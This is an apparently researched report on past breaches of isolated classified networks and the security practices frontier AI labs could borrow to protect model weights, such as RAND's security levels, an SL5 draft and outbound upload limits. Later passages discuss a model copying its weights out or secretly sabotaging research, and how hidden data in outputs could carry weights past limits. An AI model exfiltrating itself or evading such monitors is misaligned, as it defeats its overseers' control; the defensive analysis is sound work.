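The estimated cost of new workstations was modest compared with that of the shutdown. POGO, an advocacy group that campaigned for the change, wrote that in 2000 the Energy Department had estimated $10 million to $15 million for its entire complex. The later estimate for Los Alamos alone was $30 million to $40 million. Even that is at most a third of the lower estimate for the 2004 shutdown, though new workstations wouldn't have prevented the safety problems that also contributed to the shutdown.

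The changes didn't end the losses. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006. Police found the documents in her home during a drug raid. According to Fox News (2015), the Energy Department's inspector general called the laboratory's security "seriously flawed" despite tens of millions of dollars in upgrades. In several important areas, rules didn't exist or staff didn't follow them consistently.

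### The 2008 infection of military networks

The military's classified networks are far larger than a laboratory's, and many people have reason to move files onto them. In 2008, someone in the Middle East moved data from an unclassified network to a classified one on a thumb drive that also carried malware. Deputy defense secretary William Lynn later admitted that "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to CHDS's *2008 cyberattack United States DoD*.

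The Associated Press (2010) reported that Lynn called the infection the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. He said the software had spread undetected on both kinds of network and created a position from which data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control". This describes what the software could do and doesn't establish that any secrets were taken.

Lynn attributed the attack to a foreign intelligence service. Shachtman reported in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (2010) that some of the troops who had worked to contain the software doubted this. The software was a variant of a relatively harmless worm that was already three years old. If the troops were right, the case is more worrying in one respect, because a common worm reached classified computers without anyone aiming it at them.

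The Pentagon responded in November 2008 by suspending the use of removable media. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* lists memory sticks, external drives, cameras and handheld computers among the prohibited devices. People still had to move files between networks. The department partly lifted the ban about 15 months later, according to SC Magazine's *Pentagon official reveals most significant military breach*.

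### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), took an estimated 1.5 million classified documents and gave some of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) gives that estimate, following a two-year inquiry. One person reviewing the documents at one minute each would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years, so they can't have gone through anything like Livermore's review of outgoing files.

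According to Internet Law Commentary's *Edward Snowden*, a lawyer's summary of the committee's findings, the NSA let employees and contractors use removable media even if their work didn't require it. The agency had apparently not applied the lesson of the 2008 infection to everyone with access to its networks.

The House Intelligence Committee said Edward Snowden's disclosures had done tremendous damage. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, replied that the committee had no remotely credible evidence of harm, according to Fox News' *Congressional report slams NSA leaker Edward Snowden*. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. There is clearer evidence that the agencies were slow to fix their security. Three years after the disclosures began, the committee still thought that the NSA and other agencies had not done enough to prevent another leak on that scale.

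Jack Teixeira's case was more a failure of supervision than of equipment. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had access to the Pentagon's top-secret network. The Air Force inspector general found that he had shared classified information in online chat rooms. According to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023), people in his unit had confused access to a system with a need to know what was on it. A technician needs access to a server to repair it but doesn't need to read the intelligence reports on it.

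Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* reports that some members of the airman's unit knew about as many as four instances of his questionable activity but didn't raise their concerns above squadron level. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that it relieved the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. As at Los Alamos in 2004, many people who had done nothing wrong could no longer do their normal work.

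### Why isolation didn't prevent these losses

None of these cases involved an outsider breaking into an isolated network over the internet. Lee, Snowden, Teixeira and the contract employee all had authorized access. The 2008 software came from outside, but a person with access to both networks carried it across. No one proved that the missing hard drives ever left the secure building.

This pattern is partly true by definition, because data can leave a network with no internet connection only with a person or through a transfer route that somebody set up. The fact that insiders were behind the losses is therefore weak evidence of whether insiders are unusually dangerous. It does suggest that once a system is isolated, further security spending should go toward protecting the transfer routes and limiting what each person can reach.

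The Lee case is also indirect evidence of what the isolation had prevented. The government's main complaint was that Lee had moved the weapon codes to a part of the system that people could reach from outside the laboratory. A remote attacker had no route to the files before then, but afterward a stolen password might have been enough to get them.

Isolating a system also can't stop people from leaving with what they know. Baker and Hamilton pointed out that the scientists of X Division walk out every day with the most sensitive nuclear information in their minds. An AI lab's researchers likewise carry its research ideas in their minds, though not its weights.

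### Attacks that leave no public record

Known failures could easily lead readers to underestimate isolation, because an attack that it stops rarely leads to an investigation. Suppose 100 remote attackers and five insiders try to steal from isolated systems. Isolation stops 99 of the remote attackers, but four of the insiders succeed. The public record would then contain four thefts by insiders and one by a remote attacker. Without isolation, there might have been 104 thefts, 100 of them by remote attackers. The share of insiders among known cases therefore can't measure the value of an air gap.

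The record is also missing successful thefts. Snowden and Teixeira became known because the information they took appeared in public, whereas a spy would try to keep the theft secret. Lee's transfers went unnoticed for years. The 2008 infection stayed classified until 2010, and similar incidents may still be secret. Known cases therefore probably underrepresent professional spies relative to leakers and careless employees.

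The investigations are therefore good evidence of how data can leave an isolated system, but not of how often it does. They are more useful for judging repairs, because the test is whether a repair closes the route the investigators found.

### Repairs that addressed a cause

Some of the responses closed the route that a person or file had taken. Others mostly stopped people from working:

| Response | Problem it addressed | Burden on ordinary work |
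|---|---|---|
| Barriers between classified and open computers, 1999 | One person could move files across | Mainly affects transfers |
| Two-person authorization for outgoing files, 1999 | One person could approve their own transfer | Delays each outgoing file |
| Moving data from portable media to secure networks, 2003 to 2008 | Staff could lose or carry away small items | Large one-time cost, then fewer items to count |
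| Security program for all staff, June 1999 | General lack of awareness | Two days for everyone, including people with no classified work |
| Shutdown of Los Alamos, 2004 to 2005 | False inventory records, along with unrelated safety problems | Months of lost work, at $121 million to $370 million |
| Pentagon ban on removable media, 2008 | Infected drives | Blocked legitimate transfers as well |

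The shutdowns are harder to judge than they appear in the table, because the laboratories made useful repairs during them. The 1999 shutdown lasted only two weeks and ended with new barriers in place. Stopping the machines while the known route was still open may well have been reasonable.

The 2004 shutdown is harder to defend as a security measure. Reviewers at Los Alamos found 3,477 safety and security concerns but let staff fix 3,047 of them, or 88%, after work resumed. The laboratory also stopped unclassified computing, which could hardly have affected the disks. A suspension limited to classified media, like the one at the other sites, would have allowed the same inventory at a much lower cost. But it wouldn't have dealt with the accidents, which the director also had good reason to take seriously.

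Punishment is the response most likely to backfire. The employees who falsified the 2004 inventory turned a clerical error into a suspected loss of nuclear secrets. The public reports don't establish why they did it, but Baker and Hamilton had warned four years earlier that fear of prosecution would make people hide their mistakes. If an employee could have safely said that the disks were never made, the search might have ended in a day.

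Baker and Hamilton also wanted security offices to consult the staff before changing the rules. This takes little effort, and it would have shown the problem with the rule that stopped long programs from running, because anyone who used those programs could have pointed out that they took hours.

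## Which practices frontier AI labs could adopt

In most of the known failures of classified systems, data left through a poorly guarded transfer route or with someone who had more access than their job required. Security proposals for AI labs focus on the same weaknesses, and many of the proposed remedies come from classified computing.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known proposal is the 2024 report in which RAND defined five security levels for AI systems, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it:

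| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Example of a measure that protects weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Record who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware |
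| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND calls for a complete air gap only at SL5, but its recommendations for lower levels also borrow from government practice. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights would go through a program like the Defense Department's for judging the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. Nobody could bring a phone or laptop near the machines. SL5 adds armed guards and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, although RAND doesn't think the government needs to accredit the site.

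Under the recommendations for SL3, at most 100 people could run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule developers and executives.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. There seems to be no public test of a complete SL4 or SL5 system at an AI lab, so estimates of how well those levels would work rest on informed judgment.

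Two later works extend the 2024 report. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal research ideas and sets out a separate five-level scale for protecting them. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level for model weights.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues have gone furthest in turning SL5 into something engineers could build, with a draft (version 0.1) dated March 2026. They want AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They aim to defend against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security chiefs and engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but don't necessarily endorse every requirement.

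The design has two zones. Staff and AI models write code and run experiments in a large air-gapped network. The weight enclaves are inside that network and run only tested and signed programs. The connections out of each enclave have a physical speed limit, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't send the weights out in a useful time.

Incoming data waits in a physically separate staging area while software checks it for poisoned training examples and other attacks on AI models. People review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such content when a skilled attacker designs it.

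The draft also requires AI chips that can keep the weights hidden from their host computers. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement because their protection depends partly on the host computer's processor. Chipmakers need years to add such features, which is the main reason for writing the standard now. The draft doesn't yet give a number for the enclaves' speed limit.

### What AI labs say they do now

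Anthropic has published the most about limiting outgoing data. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and an allowlist of programs for staff devices. It also announces "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but gives no figures. In the accompanying technical report, Anthropic says these measures protect against non-state attackers, which would put the measures at roughly SL3.

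Anthropic is less definite about going further. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its February 2026 announcement of a new safety policy, cites RAND and says Anthropic may be unable to reach the higher levels alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, keeps recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* presents its own plans as goals. By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had begun two "moonshot" research projects, part of a plan that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as aiming for unprecedented levels of security. The company removes some details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.

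OpenAI has long restricted outgoing connections. An older post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes a network that blocks research programs from contacting any outside address that isn't on an approved list. Another OpenAI post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, calls for stronger isolation and for AI chips that can protect weights while using them.

OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, after a breach involving Hugging Face and tests in which its Astra model did so well that the company couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements, isolated its test environments and restricted the model's access to tools and networks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security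 With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* adds that a monitoring system inspects the tokens the models produce. These measures address the risk of harmful actions by the model at least as much as the risk of theft.

Neither company appears to have announced an air gap around its frontier training. Everyday practice may also have been looser than the policies suggest. In *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Thiergart said that AI labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 forbids. She expected this to become less common.

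### How long a weight file would take to leave

A limit on outbound data works because model weights are large and most research results are small. It stops theft even if nobody recognizes the stolen file. If a weight file is 1 TB and reviewers let out 1 MB of text a day, an attacker who controlled every byte of that text would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to get the whole file out.

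Suppose the same model serves customers and writes a trillion tokens a day, at 4 bytes each. The service then sends out 4 TB a day, four times the size of the weight file. A limit of 1 MB a day would shut the service down, while one high enough to keep it running would let the weights out in six hours.

RAND suggests several limits between these extremes. The table shows how long each would delay the theft of a 1 TB file if the thief could use the whole allowance:

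| Outbound limit | Average per day | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed text | 1 MB | 2,700 years |
| RAND's limit for one server, 400 KB an hour (SL3) | 9.6 MB | 285 years |
| RAND's quota for one researcher, 1 GB a month (SL3) | 33 MB | 83 years |
| RAND's hardware limit, 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 137 MB | 20 years |
| RAND's limit for an isolated network, 50 GB a month (SL5) | 1.6 GB | 20 months |
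| Customer service, a trillion tokens a day | 4 TB | 6 hours |

Oddly, the SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is looser than the SL4 limit for models smaller than 12 TB. The SL4 limit would still apply to network connections because the levels are cumulative, and several people must approve anything that leaves an isolated network. But an AI lab with a smaller model shouldn't copy the 50 GB limit.

The times in the table are also optimistic, because a thief could compress the weights to 4 bits each and still have a good model, or take only part of it. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file. That cuts the 20 months to two months, but human-reviewed text would still take 270 years.

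Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in 2024, proposes a way for customer services to send much less data. It describes two data centers. The inner one runs the valuable model, and the outer one handles customer requests. Both also run a weaker model, which the AI lab could tolerate losing, to predict the stronger model's output. The inner data center sends only corrections to those predictions, and the outer one uses them to reconstruct the answer.

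Greenblatt optimistically guesses that each token would then take 0.1 bits. A trillion tokens a day would come to 12.5 GB, and at that rate a thief could extract the weights in 80 days. The thief probably couldn't use all of that traffic, because most of it is answers to real customers, who would notice if the answers turned strange. If the thief could use 1% of it, the theft would take about 22 years.

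The share of traffic that could carry hidden data is therefore very important, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) offers a way to limit it. The method estimates how likely it is that each token came from the model that was supposed to write it, which lets a defender calculate how much hidden data the answers could carry. It doesn't help if the model itself reveals its weights as part of its normal behavior.

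### How an AI lab differs from a national laboratory

National laboratories and secret cloud regions have solved some of these problems under easier conditions:

| | National laboratory | Secret cloud region | Frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Cleared by the government | Cleared US citizens | Recruited from many countries, without clearances |
| Release pace | Machines last for years, and outside AI models arrive months late | Frequent updates, some well after the commercial cloud | New models every few months, with constant changes to code |
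| Size | 2,560 AI chips in Venado | Several data centers | Often 100,000 AI chips or more, sometimes at several sites |
| Outside software | Many packages, but the main programs change slowly | Mostly the company's own, plus a vetted catalog | Many packages that change quickly |
| Customers | Cleared staff at a few laboratories | Government agencies and contractors on private networks | The general public, over the internet |

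The more chips a lab uses, the more it has to replace. If 5% of 100,000 chips need replacing each year, about 14 leave the building every day, and someone has to make sure that none of them still holds weights. Using more chips also makes it more likely that a training run will need several sites, with large transfers between enclaves carried on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training runs could exchange updates by disk once a day, but no frontier AI lab is known to train this way.

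An AI lab has a big advantage over a national laboratory because it can run its own newest model inside the enclosure without waiting for a supplier to deliver one. It would mostly avoid the long delays in getting models onto classified systems. A researcher who can't look up an error message on the internet can ask the model, which probably knows the answer. The model can also write a replacement for a missing package, or go through logs that outside engineers aren't allowed to see.

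This suits AI research done largely by AI models, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to be the first kind of work to need SL5. An AI lab doing that research would get more of a model's value from using it internally and less from customers, so less data would have to leave.

But internal use can also reach the limit. In the SL5 draft, the model sits in a weight enclave and its experiments run outside, so everything it writes for those experiments crosses the enclave's boundary. Under RAND's limit of 5% of the model's size a year, a 1 TB model could send out about 34 million uncompressed tokens a day. Eight AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock, would use that up. With compression to 0.1 bits per token, the limit would allow about 2,500 agents.

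The draft suggests keeping the model's reasoning inside and sending out only results, or sending a short plan for a weaker model to carry out. Greenblatt would put the researchers' computers in or next to the data center and apply the strict limit to the whole site. His version is easier to work with, but it gives an intruder more machines on which to gather the weights.

The newest model may itself be a threat. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider, but their draft includes no measures specifically against it. Limits on outgoing data would work against both a human thief and a model trying to copy itself out, but they wouldn't stop a model from secretly sabotaging an experiment.

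### Bringing in software and data

A scheduled package mirror is probably the easiest practice to copy. AI researchers depend on many of the same Python packages as Livermore's users, and waiting until the next morning for a forgotten one is a minor nuisance. A mirror is a modest extra step if a network already blocks unapproved outside connections, as OpenAI's did.

But an AI lab should be stricter than Livermore about what gets into the mirror. At Livermore, any user's request can add a package, and a state that wanted frontier weights would have good reason to plant a malicious one. Holding new releases for a week would give other people time to discover the bad ones, but some security fixes can't wait that long. At SL3, RAND wants critical fixes on staff devices within two days and on production systems within seven. The mirror therefore needs a fast route for urgent fixes, with a person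 checking each one.

A mirror alone isn't enough inside a weight enclave. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms could pass a strict review, because each depends on so many other packages. The AI lab would have to secure all of those packages or write a smaller platform. That looked like an enormous job in 2024. It should take much less work now that models can write most of the code, but someone still has to check the result.

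One-way inbound links would suit frontier labs' training data. RAND mentions a rumor that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB, and a link of one gigabit per second would carry 10 TB in about 22 hours. The main weakness of these links is that the sender can't tell whether a file arrived. This is less serious for training data than for software, because losing a few documents will hardly affect a training run, while a software package with a missing piece won't install.

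One-way links alone can't serve customers, because requests have to go in and answers have to come out. A workable compromise is to use one-way cables for the large flow of incoming data and a separate slow cable for everything that leaves. Redwood Research suggests monitoring the outgoing cable with several independent devices, preferably simple ones from different manufacturers. RAND also suggests using one-way links to send security logs to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them.

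### Letting results out

Human review of outgoing files suits a small research enclave. Two reviewers would together need about 80 minutes to check 1 MB of text, at the speed a careful reader could read a Livermore sample file. This workload is manageable if most researchers send out short summaries and charts.

Human review of every file is unworkable for a customer service. Reading 4 TB a day at the same speed, with two reviewers per file, would take around 650,000 full-time staff. Software can read that much, but the protection then depends entirely on how good the software is.

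Even in a research enclave, reviewers at an AI lab would have a harder job than Livermore's, who can consult written guides to what is classified. AI labs don't seem to have anything as detailed for research ideas, and a single sentence about a training method could be worth a lot to a competitor. Reviewers could reliably check a file's size and format, which is enough to protect the weights. An AI lab that also wants to protect its ideas would first have to write down which ones are secret.

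### Doing as much work as possible outside

AI labs could readily adopt Livermore's practice of keeping a smaller, unclassified version of its main machine. A lab could run the same software on a less protected cluster, with an older or smaller model whose theft it could tolerate. Researchers would find most of their mistakes there, where they can install packages freely and rerun a program in seconds. The SL5 draft allows this because lower-risk models stay outside the weight enclaves.

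The twin is also useful for research in its own right, as Tuolumne is at Livermore. A twin one-tenth the size of a 100,000-chip cluster would have 10,000 chips, enough for many experiments. It can't support all research, though, because some behavior appears only in the newest model. A safety researcher studying whether that model hides its reasoning can test her tools on an older one, but she eventually has to use the newest.

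Moving a machine into isolation after an open period is harder for AI labs to copy. El Capitan's open period lasted about nine months. A lab that waited that long to train on a new cluster could fall a generation of models behind. Labs also keep adding hardware, so a cluster may never be finished.

An AI lab could still have a short open period before it restricts access to a data center. Greenblatt points out that a data center holds nothing worth stealing until training starts, so people can come and go freely while they build it. The lab could use those weeks to test the machines at full scale with the vendors' engineers present.

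An attacker could use the open period to hide malicious software or a hardware device. A national laboratory faces this risk too, but an AI lab in a hurry is more likely to skip the inspection. RAND recommends keeping a protected master copy of all software that matters for security and often comparing the running systems with it. Doing this just before the open period ends, or reinstalling everything from the master copy, would remove most hidden software. Neither step would find a device built into the hardware.

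### Who runs the machines, and who approves them

AI labs can only partly copy the practice of using separate operators, because the government won't grant people security clearances just to guard a company's weights. Under the SL5 draft, only people in the most thoroughly vetted group could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. Staffing one such post around the clock would take nearly ten full-time employees. The company would rescreen this group every 13 months.

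Nationality is the hardest part. Secret regions avoid the problem by employing only US citizens, but an AI lab that did the same would lose many of its researchers. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how far the laws of states such as California and Illinois allow a company to monitor its staff. The lab could reduce the problem by keeping the group that needs screening small, since most researchers don't need to enter the machine room and many can work through an interface that never shows them the weights.

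The group also has to include people who work for other companies. AI labs rent many of their machines, and *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post by an outside critic, argues that cloud providers' employees are a gap in Anthropic's protection. In secret regions, the provider addresses this by using a separate workforce with security clearances. An AI lab could demand something similar in its contracts, but it should insist on technical skill as well as vetting, since many of Microsoft's digital escorts lacked that skill.

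Frontier labs could easily adopt formal authorization, which would require a named official to decide that a system is ready before anyone could load weights onto it. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, recently made a mistake that this kind of check could have caught before testing began. According to OpenAI, Irregular meant to isolate a set of hacking tests from the internet, but a wrong setting let the models get online.

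A lab should keep checking that a system is isolated after approving it, since someone can change a setting the next day. At SL4, RAND recommends software inside the protected system that constantly tries to reach the internet and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The initial approval should also cover a process for updates, because a lab that needed a new authorization for every model version would soon treat authorization as a formality.

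The weak point is who gives the approval. In government, the approving official answers to the owner of the secrets and has no product to launch. Under the SL5 draft, the company approves its own secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question how much assurance that provides. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi similarly complains that Anthropic promises a good argument for releasing a model but decides for itself what counts as one. Outside reviewers would help, and Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. In April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to request external review of the company's risk reports.

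### Whether isolation would slow research too much

The case against isolation is strongest for interpretability and other safety research that needs direct access to the weights. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of the restricted interfaces that SL3 allows. The SL5 draft goes further and bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, but scientists do most of this research by looking at a result, changing a line of code and running the program again.

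The working time lost depends on how long approval takes. Suppose a researcher runs 20 small programs in an eight-hour day, each depending on the last. If an automatic check takes five minutes, she loses 100 minutes, or about a fifth of the day. If a person has to approve each program and takes two hours, she can run at most four a day. If approval takes overnight, she can run only one a day, and the 20 programs take four weeks.

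eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* takes the view that even OpenAI's current measures cost too much. It calls the 20% of extra computing for monitoring a "severe efficiency tax" on AI research and describes it as a fifth of a whole cluster. That overstates the cost. OpenAI's estimate is 20% on top of the work it monitors, so if half of a cluster's computing were monitored, the extra would be 10%. Monitoring is also a different measure from isolation, and an AI lab might want it with or without an air gap.

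Greenblatt argues most clearly that the delay is bearable. He says many kinds of research never need to send data outside the local network, so a strict limit at the network's edge would hardly affect them. In 2024, he put the chance at about 25% that upload limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to break into the building. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that serious effort on limits and compression would be a useful defense. By his own account he isn't a security expert, and by his estimates a cheap and complete solution is unlikely.

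Thiergart and colleagues also think that strong security and effective research can go together. They would let AI models run unreviewed experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, which would spare most research the slow approval process. But this would do little for the interpretability researcher, because her programs have to run where the weights are.

RAND's design would suit her better. On its isolated network, engineers could run any code they liked on the weights, as long as no storage device entered or left the room. She could work at full speed and would wait only when she wanted to take something out. RAND warns that this design costs more than the other interfaces and is hard to provide for many people. It also gives a malicious insider much more freedom than the enclaves, so the security of the weights depends on the searches at the door.

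RAND's experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought they would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful. The national laboratories have published no comparison that could settle the question.

If isolation delays an AI lab's research and its rivals don't isolate theirs, the lab could lose its lead and its influence over how the technology develops. A common standard or Nevo's national sprint would reduce that risk, because everyone would slow down by a similar amount.

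Some people doubt that stopping theft would make the world safer. A LessWrong reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* worried that security strong enough to resist states could speed up an AI race by making it feel safer to join, but still thought that preventing theft was probably worthwhile.
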